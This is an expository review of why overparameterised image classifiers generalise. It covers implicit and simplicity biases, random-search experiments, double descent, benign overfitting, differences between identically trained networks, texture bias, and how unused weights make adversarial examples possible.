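In the example, the squared length is 2 + c², which is smallest at c = 0. Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias, because the objective has no term that favours short weight vectors.

Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle at a shortest fit. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent turns a linear model towards the maximum-margin classifier when the model can separate the classes. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training images. In the three-pixel example, w₃ again stays at zero.

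Zhang and colleagues tested how much of generalisation a small norm (the length of the weight vector) explains. They calculated the minimum-norm fit to the MNIST digits by solving one large system of equations, and it misclassified 1.2 percent of the test images. They then passed the images through a wavelet transform, a fixed set of filters that respond to edges and textures, and solved the equations again. The test error halved to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The norm can therefore be used to rank fits that use the same features, but not to choose between features. Zhang and colleagues call the minimum-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

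They also show that flatness cannot explain which exact fit training picks in a linear model. Many researchers link good generalisation to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. But in a linear model, the loss has the same curvature at every exact fit, whether c is 0 or −3.

### Random weights favour simple functions

Networks may also be biased towards simple functions before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They sampled as many as ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often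 each function appeared.

Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounts for roughly 1 percent of draws. Extended to all functions, this law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only about the top ten of these orders. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of answers.

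One reason is that a simple function leaves many weights free. A network answers "no" to everything if its last threshold is high enough, almost regardless of its other weights, whereas an irregular list of answers requires many weights to take particular values. Valle Pérez and colleagues also use a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which limits the probability of a function f to

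P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate length of its shortest description, and a and b depend only on the network. This is an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from being common but does not guarantee that every simple function is.

In a four-layer convolutional network applied to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the labellings that random weights were most likely to produce also had fewer images close to a class boundary.

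The bias also leads to a guarantee, if one assumes that training picks evenly from the weight settings that fit. Let P be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error then satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

For 10,000 MNIST digits sorted into two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3 percent and a guaranteed upper limit on error of 13.4 percent. This limit implies that P, the probability that a random network matches all the labels, was roughly 2 to the power of −2,050. Coin tosses would match them with a probability of 2 to the power of −10,000, so a random network is far more likely to produce the true labels. The limits for CIFAR-10 were much weaker, at 48.5 percent for the convolutional network and 51.8 percent for a fully connected one, which is about the error expected from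 guessing between two classes.

These measurements show that the bias exists, but not that it causes good generalisation. To test whether it does, Mingard and colleagues used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, and weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing their starting weights from a wider range. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

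Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with every additional bit of complexity, so complex functions are more likely overall unless the probability of each function halves at the same rate. With the narrow range of starting weights, the two effects roughly cancelled out and all levels of complexity were about equally likely, while complex functions dominated with the wide range.

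On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider range of starting weights also made networks generalise worse. This evidence is less direct because those networks were too large for the full calculation and the starting weights also affect how gradient descent proceeds.

### Searching without gradients

If most of the weight settings that fit the training data produce simple functions, almost any search should find one, and gradient descent would need no special preference for them. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several two-class tasks. They counted how often training produced each labelling of a fixed test set, and compared this with the estimated probability that random weights that fit the training data would produce the same labelling. The two agreed closely, and they concluded that the optimiser makes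 only a second-order difference. However, their estimates treat the networks as infinitely wide, and Peleg and Hein doubt that this applies to practical networks.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used random search to fit real networks. Their "guess and check" method redraws every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network labels every training image correctly. Guessing the labels of n images by coin toss, with two classes, would take about 2ⁿ attempts, or four billion for 32 images, so the experiments used between 2 and 32 training images. The network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design, with over 10,000 weights. Some settings of those weights fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test examples.

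Chiang and colleagues found that random search produced networks about as accurate as those from gradient descent, but they compared only networks with similar loss, calculated after rescaling each layer's weights. They acknowledge that without this matching, gradient descent would do "much much better".

Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights had also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights between −1 and 1, which are large enough to make the network's outputs large. With such large outputs, the loss and the corrections to the weights are close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly, so training practically stops.

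With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights averaged 83.6 percent on test images, compared with 82.8 percent for random search. From standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent. The accuracy of random search did not change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not affect which class scores highest. Random search was about 33 points better than guessing, and gradient descent from standard weights added about 13 more. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks found by random search, which already fitted the training images perfectly, accuracy on new images almost always rose.

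Widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected random search, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers made random search worse and gradient descent either worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do well with more data. Nobody can run random search on a full data set, so how much the optimiser contributes there remains unknown.

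Theorists have since studied random search for larger networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that random search generalises worse as width grows in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that multiplies weight matrices together. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks, assuming that some small network explains the labels. A large network can contain this small one in a vast number of ways, since the weights leading into unneeded units can vary widely. With enough training examples, weight settings that compute a good function therefore far outnumber those that merely fit the training data.

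Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem's guaranteed error is the product of both networks' widths and depths, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, and so about nine million weights, while a network with three layers of ten units would be enough. The product is then 300,000. It still rises with the size of the large network, so the theorem explains why unnecessary size does limited harm, but not why it helps. When some labels are wrong, the guaranteed error becomes roughly the large network's width times the share of wrong labels, so with 1,000 units per layer the guarantee is useless even if only one label in 1,000 is wrong.

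### Architecture and augmentation

When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without regularisers, a small Inception network reached 85.75 percent test accuracy and a fully connected network reached 52.39 percent, although both fitted every training label. Both used the same labels and basic optimiser, so the 33-point difference must come mainly from the architecture and the assumptions about images built into convolution. They also differed in depth and step size, and only the Inception had normalisation layers, but those differences account for less than four points. Other sources of bias had much smaller effects on the Inception's accuracy here, with random cropping adding 3.6 points and weight decay 0.3.

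In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of a network's architecture from the effect of what it learns. They calculated a minimum-norm fit to CIFAR-10 using a measure of similarity based on raw pixels, and its accuracy was 54 percent, close to that of the trained fully connected network. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, accuracy rose to 83 percent, close to that of the trained Inception. Convolution therefore helps a great deal even when the filters are random.

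Augmentation works differently, by adding constraints, as the altered copy did when it fixed c at 0. Its effect can be larger than it was on CIFAR-10. The fuller augmentation used on ImageNet raised accuracy by 13 points.

### Double descent

The minimum-norm fit also helps explain double descent, in which error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training set. To see how an extra weight can help, suppose the correct output is always the value of the first pixel.

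- With one training image, (1, 0) with label 1, the minimum-norm fit is (1, 0). For the new image (1, 1) it gives the correct output, 1.
- A second training image, (1, 0.01), has the slightly wrong label 1.1. Two weights now have to satisfy two equations, and the only fit is (1, 10). For the new image it gives 11.
- A third pixel is 1 in the second training image and 0 in the other images. The minimum-norm fit is now about (1, 0.001, 0.1), and its output for the new image is 1.001.

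With two weights, the model can fit the wrong label only by making one of them very large. With a third weight, it can fit that label without making any weight very large. More data can also make a model worse. In this example, the two-weight model was better with one training image than with two.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studies this effect by keeping the number of weights d fixed and varying the number of training examples n. The curve has a simple formula when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the true weight vector has length 1 and the label noise has variance σ². The expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit, not counting the noise in new labels, is

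(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1, and

σ²·d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1.

The term 1 − n/d is the share of the true rule that the data do not determine, and the terms with σ² are the effect of fitting noisy labels. The curve for 1,000 weights and a noise variance of 0.01 is as follows.

| Training examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
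| 990 | 1.11 |
| 1,010 | 1.11 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of examples from 900 to 990 makes the error almost six times as large. If the number of examples is fixed and the number of weights grows instead, the error again peaks where the two numbers are about equal.

Image classifiers can show the same pattern. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 percent of the labels corrupted. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the pattern is most prominent with added label noise and less pronounced when training stops early. It generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers improve with size, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). Engineers can therefore often avoid the peak.

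Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that researchers described double descent about three decades ago and that it also occurs in linear models. He adds that, past the peak in test error, larger models fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible. If a larger family of functions includes a smaller one, its smoothest fit is at least as smooth as the smaller family's. Double descent therefore shows that extra weights need not do harm. It depends on a training method that finds small or smooth fits, and it does not explain why such fits should classify photographs correctly.

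### When fitting noise does little harm

A model can sometimes fit wrong labels exactly and still predict almost as well as if the labels had been right. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett and colleagues that splits the fitted function into a simple part that makes the useful predictions and a "spiky" part that adjusts the output at the training examples but changes it very little elsewhere.

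In a linear model this works if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which determine the label, and weakly in a great many others. Take 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions with variance 1 and a million weak ones with variance 0.00001 each. The minimum-norm fit has three sources of error:

- Estimating ten strong weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds about 10/1,000, or 1 percent, of the noise variance.
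- The weak directions store the remaining noise. A new input matches this stored pattern only by chance, which adds about 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percent, of the noise variance.
- The weak directions also absorb a little of the real rule. Their total variance is 10, compared with 1,000 examples times a variance of 1 for each strong direction, so the strong weights come out about 1 percent too small.

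The noise is harmless only when the strong directions are few, the weak directions far outnumber the training examples, and the total variance of the weak directions is not too large. With 500 strong directions, estimating their weights would add a large part of the noise variance to the error. With only 2,000 weak directions, the stored noise would add about as much error as the label noise. If each weak direction had 100 times the variance, the strong weights would shrink by half.

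It is unclear whether image classifiers meet these conditions, since the analysis covers linear models and two-layer networks that behave almost linearly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, so fitting those labels did harm generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a result by Ohad Shamir that benign overfitting on one learning problem rules it out on certain others.

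### The dispute over Occam's razor

Many of these explanations amount to the claim that training picks a simple function and that simple functions generalise. Wilson argues that a flexible model, a loss that penalises a poor fit and a preference for simpler fits are enough to reproduce benign overfitting. Researchers who make such arguments often invoke Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

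In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that this use of the principle lacks the proof that supported the older use. In classical theory, a model class with little capacity provably has a small generalisation gap, whatever the source of the data. This guarantee depends on the class as a whole, not on the individual functions in it, so it also holds for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. A short formula does not ensure a small capacity either. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the class can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

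In the newer explanations, an individual function is simple if it has a small norm, is smooth or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to generalisation without further assumptions. These properties also depend on the language used to describe the function. On MNIST, for example, the wavelet model had the larger norm but made half as many errors. Compression bounds do give a guarantee for a single network, but the guarantee is good only if a code chosen in advance happens to give short descriptions to functions that fit the data, which is itself an assumption about the data.

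Despite the objection, simplicity is more than another name for success, because Valle Pérez and colleagues measured it without using accuracy on new data. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity, networks generalised worse, so the preference does seem to have an effect. But it helped little with complex targets, so it can explain success on photographs only if their labels follow a rule that is simple for the network in question. The gap between convolutional and fully connected networks suggests that the choice of language matters as much as the preference for simplicity.

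Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why image labels might follow such a rule. They find the claim that the world is simple too broad to explain much. People may also make data simpler by the way they collect and classify it. Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) propose, more narrowly, that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. This fits with Damien Teney and colleagues' finding that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data. Explanations of this kind are less general than Occam's razor, but experiments can test them.

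A preference for simplicity can also lead training to pick the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that work only in the setting the training data came from. Testing on held-out images from the same setting would not reveal the mistake.

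## How identically trained classifiers differ

One can test what a training procedure determines by retraining the same network on the same images and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Whatever the labels and the inductive bias together determine should stay the same, and whatever changes depends on chance.

### Fifty runs of one network

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), on ImageNet in 30 separate runs, starting from a version already trained on 300 million other images. They tested all 80 networks on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially damaged copies of the ImageNet validation images.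 The table gives average accuracies in percent and standard deviations between runs in percentage points, with the ImageNet-C damage at its strongest setting.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Standard deviation | BiT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
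| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.4 points means that the best and worst of 50 networks would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, compared with half a point on the validation set. Validation accuracy did not help predict which networks would classify damaged images more accurately, because its correlations with accuracy on those images were too weak to distinguish from zero.

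D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar failure, in which the training images contain a misleading pattern that any accurate classifier would use. That would give every run the same defect, whereas these runs differ. But the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 56 points on average, and nearly all of that loss is common to the 50 runs. The ImageNet labels did not necessarily cause this loss, because the runs also share an architecture, an optimiser and an augmentation method. The BiT networks, which were pretrained before training on the same ImageNet labels, lost only 31 points.

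Differences between runs are much larger for individual images than for average accuracy. Two ResNets disagreed on 16.0 percent of the ImageNet validation images and 50.9 percent of the ObjectNet images, while two BiT networks disagreed on 6.4 and 25.3 percent. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. On validation images from those classes, the ResNets disagreed on 24.5 percent and the BiT networks on 9.4 percent. Disagreement on ObjectNet was therefore about twice as high as on validation images of the same classes for the ResNets, and 2.7 times as high for the BiT networks.

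The BiT runs, which used more data, were more accurate than the ResNets and disagreed with each other at most half as much, but they were not interchangeable. On images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet, their accuracy varied more than that of the ResNets. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the extra data, because BiT is a larger network and its 30 runs all started from one pre-trained copy, so they differed only in the last stage of training. If each run had been pre-trained separately, they would probably have disagreed more.

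D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights of the final training stage. The networks' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the small sample did not seem to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

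Changing the random seed explores only a few of the functions that fit the data, so agreement between runs does not prove that the labels determine the answer. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several networks together and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input. The penalty for each pair was the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, the directions of change in the input that raise each network's output fastest. Three models trained this way to answer questions about pictures gave the same answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different parts of the picture.

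Two networks could satisfy this penalty and still give the same answer for every photograph. Most possible changes to the pixels are off-manifold, meaning they lead away from the set of natural images, and the networks could differ only in how they respond to those changes. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

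### Two random draws of the same model

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. It has one hidden layer whose weights W are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the output weights θ:

f(x) = θ·σ(Wx)

Here σ is a non-linear function, such as ReLU. When there are more hidden units than training examples, the analysis uses the minimum-norm fit. The correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

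The calculation assumes that the numbers of input values, hidden units and training examples all grow large in fixed proportion. Two independent draws of W then produce models with practically the same held-out error, but their mistakes are, in effect, nearly unrelated. The two functions are almost as close to orthogonal as that error allows, meaning that the product of their outputs averages close to zero over all inputs. They cannot be completely orthogonal because both approximate the same rule.

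For any draw W₀, D'Amour and colleagues could find a small fixed vector x₀ that roughly tripled the error of the model built on W₀ when added to every test input. Adding the same vector hardly affected a model built on another draw.

A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has 10,000 independent values with variance 1, so its length is about 100. Model A's output is wrong by u·x, where the vector u has length 0.1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. Shifting every input by a distance s in the direction of u adds 0.1·s to the mistake, and the mean squared error becomes

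0.01 + 0.01·s².

Shifting the inputs by a distance s along u triples model A's error when s is √2, only 1.4 percent of an input's length. Model B is wrong by v·x, where v is as long as u but points in an unrelated direction. Unrelated directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the same shift adds almost nothing to model B's error. The two models have the same held-out error, although each is sensitive to shifts in a different direction.

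The analysis proves that equal errors can conceal different weaknesses, but it uses random inputs, an untrained hidden layer and a shift chosen with knowledge of the model. Ordinary changes of camera or lighting need not resemble such a shift. (The next section examines whether adversarial examples arise this way.)

### How much of the variation is real

Held-out accuracy varies slightly between training runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data each time. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, the standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan argues that most of the variation comes from the limited size of the test set, so retraining a network many times and keeping the best one is almost useless.

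To test whether the higher-scoring runs were better classifiers, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. After very short training, however, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

Whether a fully trained network mislabels one test image is almost independent of whether it mislabels another. For example, 36.2 percent of runs labelled one test image correctly and 60.7 percent labelled another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83 percent. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than two percentage points from the share expected under independence.

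Let εᵢ be the share of runs that mislabel image i. If all mistakes were independent, the variance of accuracy over n test images would be

(1/n²)·Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly below the measured 0.149. The excess gives an estimate of how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of test images:

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points.

Jordan's own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.033. The same calculation for 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet gives the following results.

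| Test images | Estimated real standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The seed hardly affects how good a network is on images from the training source, but it has a real effect on shifted images. This agrees with what D'Amour and colleagues found. In their tests, the spread of accuracies on the validation set was no larger than random mistakes would produce, but the spread on ObjectNet was. In Jordan's figures, the standard deviation on these natural shifts is about a quarter of a point at most, so the 2.4 points for pixelated images are an extreme case.

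A run that did well on one shifted test set usually did no better than other runs on the rest. The main exception was a modest correlation between results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like pictures. The runs therefore seem to differ in several unrelated ways rather than in general robustness.

Training runs that reach the same accuracy still produce networks that classify some images differently. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same seed, but multiplied one starting weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. Training amplifies even a tiny difference, so the variation does not depend on any particular source of randomness. By contrast, a regularised linear model, which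 has a single best fit, varied by less than 0.01 points between runs.

Augmentation made training runs more consistent with one another. Removing augmentation and removing 80 percent of the training images each lowered accuracy to about 87.5 percent, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. One would expect this if augmentation constrains the classifier in ways that the labels do not, although Jordan regards the mechanism as unknown.

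### A repeated ImageNet test

If held-out accuracy left most of a network's behaviour undetermined, it should poorly predict accuracy on newly collected images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the procedures behind the original test sets. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 more pictures from the collection of 80 million small images. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them. This ImageNet set is the ImageNet-V2 in the table above.

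Every network did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well. For ImageNet it was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. A ResNet with 152 layers, for example, scored 78.3 percent on the original images. The formula predicts 66.7 percent on the new ones, and the measured figure was 67.0. AlexNet came 64th on both sets.

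Chance cannot explain the drop, because accuracy on 10,000 images is uncertain by only about one point. The results also count against the more worrying possibility that researchers had fitted their designs to the old test images by comparing models on them for nearly ten years. If they had, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old images went with 1.11 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

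Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, reached the same conclusion without new images. They altered test images, for instance by moving them a few pixels, to make a network fail more often, then reweighted the results to estimate its ordinary error rate. This estimate should differ from the error rate measured on the original images if the network has been fitted to them. The method detected that ImageNet networks were fitted to their training images, but detected no fit to the test images.

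Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the networks recovered almost exactly their original accuracies. Fairly small differences in how researchers select images can therefore change accuracy by ten points, far more than changing the random seed does.

The stable rankings are good evidence that networks with higher held-out accuracy are also more accurate on images from similar sources. They are consistent with the differences between seeds because the ranked networks' accuracy ranged from 21 to 83 percent on the original ImageNet images, while retrained copies of one network differ by fractions of a point. The new images also closely resemble the old ones. Under stronger distribution shifts, networks with the same validation accuracy can differ by many points, as Liu and colleagues found for a ResNet and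 a transformer.

### Estimating error from disagreement

How often two runs disagree can indicate how often each is wrong. Two networks with the same error rate e could disagree on no images, if they made identical mistakes, or on a fraction as high as 2e, if they never erred on the same image. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate was usually close to e. ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different starting weights had an error rate of 33.7 percent and disagreed on 30.7 percent of test images. When the training images differed as well, the figures were 33.6 and 34.8 percent. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate error on new images without labelling them.

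The estimate works if the runs, taken together, are calibrated. Calibration means that when 80 percent of the runs call an image a cat, it really is a cat 80 percent of the time. Suppose there are 100 such images and the other 20 percent of runs answer "dog":

- Two runs disagree on an image with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
- The 80 cats cause an average run 80 × 0.2 = 16 mistakes, and the 20 dogs cause it 20 × 0.8 = 16, or 32 in total.

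The error rate and the rate at which two runs disagree are therefore both 32 percent. For two classes and any share q, both equal 2q(1 − q), and Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more classes. The equality holds for the group, not for each image. A run is wrong about a given cat 20 percent of the time and about a given dog 80 percent of the time, and these deviations from 32 percent cancel out across the group.

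The condition evidently fails on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues had an error rate of 24.1 percent but disagreed on only 16.0 percent of images, so disagreement would have underestimated the error by a third. BiT had an error rate of 13.8 percent and 6.4 percent disagreement, an underestimate of more than half. Many mistakes were therefore common to most runs. Some of them may be labelling errors, because networks that all reject a wrong label are all marked wrong.

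The estimate can also fail when the test images differ in style from the training images. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches after training them on one of these. With pre-trained networks, the estimate was roughly right for all but three combinations, among them training on photographs and testing on sketches. But identifying the exceptions requires labels for the new images, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of error matters most.

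### Shape and texture

Some biases are common to all runs of a network even though the labels do not require them. In ordinary photographs, an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur, so a classifier can rely on either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues with 1,280 artificial images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

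| Viewer | Answers that matched the shape, in percent |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

The architecture does not force this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes the link between texture and class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. The network then followed shape in 81 percent of its answers, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2 percent, against 76.1 percent for the standard network. The repainted images also add information, because the network learns from them that texture is irrelevant. The experiment therefore shows that one architecture can learn either preference, but not that both are equally good for ordinary photographs.

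*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that its largest model relied on shape and texture in proportions closer to people's than earlier models did. That model differs from a ResNet-50 in design and training data as well as size, so size may not be the only reason.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the older networks preferred texture at all. It points out that the "texture" in the artificial images includes colour and pieces of outline, and covers the background as well as the object. In addition, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have steered them towards shape.

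Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83 percent when they destroyed the overall shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the patches. When they used a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes, the network kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. The network seems to have relied mainly on small shapes, such as parts of an object.

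This method has a weakness too, because shuffled patches look unlike anything in the training set, and a network might fail on them for that reason alone. Still, both experiments showed that training can change what a fixed architecture relies on. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which probably includes stronger augmentation and regularisation, kept 62 percent of its accuracy on the finer grid. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65 percent. Models trained on images with text came closest to people among those that Burgert and colleagues tested.

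### Recent measurements of agreement

How much models disagree about an image is partly predictable. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) describes a method that predicts how similarly different models will represent a given image internally. In one test on ImageNet, predicted and measured agreement had a correlation of 0.58. The method also worked on other data sets and on shifted versions of ImageNet, but its predictions became unreliable when the images contained heavy noise.

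Classifiers can disagree often about images designed to divide them. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures on which four adversarially trained ImageNet networks would disagree, then showed the pictures to people and to 17 other robust classifiers. On average, two people chose the same category for 81.3 percent of the pictures, two of the 17 classifiers for 67.2 percent, and a classifier and a person for 67.3 percent.

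The pictures were designed to make four networks disagree, and those four did far worse. When the design targeted them directly, they matched people's choices about as often as expected by chance. As in the random-feature model, inputs chosen against one network reduced that network's performance most. But the 17 other networks still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, so separately trained networks shared part of the weakness.

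## Whether adversarial examples come from what the data leave open

Identically trained networks differ most on images unlike their training data, and an attacker can make images that no camera would produce. Adversarial examples may therefore exist because the labelled images never determined how the network should classify such inputs. The argument has three premises:

- Natural images vary in only a few of the directions in which pixel values can change.
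- Training does not set the slope of the network's function, meaning how fast its output changes, in the other directions (the off-manifold ones).
- An attacker can find a steep slope among those directions and use it to change the answer.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the principal components of CIFAR-10 and found that 216 of the 3,072 possible directions account for 95 percent of the variance. The other 2,856 directions are nearly empty but still contain 5 percent of the variance. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated that between 9 and 32 directions are available close to any one CIFAR-10 image, depending on the method.

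The third premise is hardly in doubt, because anyone who knows the weights can calculate the slope. The dispute is mostly about the second.

### Weights that training never changes

In the three-pixel example, the weight of the unused third pixel kept its starting value. Suppose that instead of one such pixel there are 150,000 unused values, about as many as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and that each of their weights starts at either +0.05 or −0.05. Training leaves all of them alone. Together they form a vector of length

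0.05 × √150,000 ≈ 19.4.

An attacker can take the first training image, whose output is 1, and move every unused value slightly against the sign of its weight. If the perturbation has length 0.1, the output falls by 0.1 × 19.4, or about 1.9, and the image changes class. Each value moves by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one of the usual 255 brightness steps (0.0039). A random perturbation of the same length typically moves the output by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The chosen perturbation is √150,000, or about 390, times as effective, so a network can be easy to attack even if camera noise barely changes its output.

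Starting weights of 0.05 are large for so many inputs. With a standard starting variance of 1/150,000, each weight would be about 0.0026 and the unused weights would have a total length of about 1. To get the same effect, the attacker would have to change each value by a little over one brightness step, which is still invisible.

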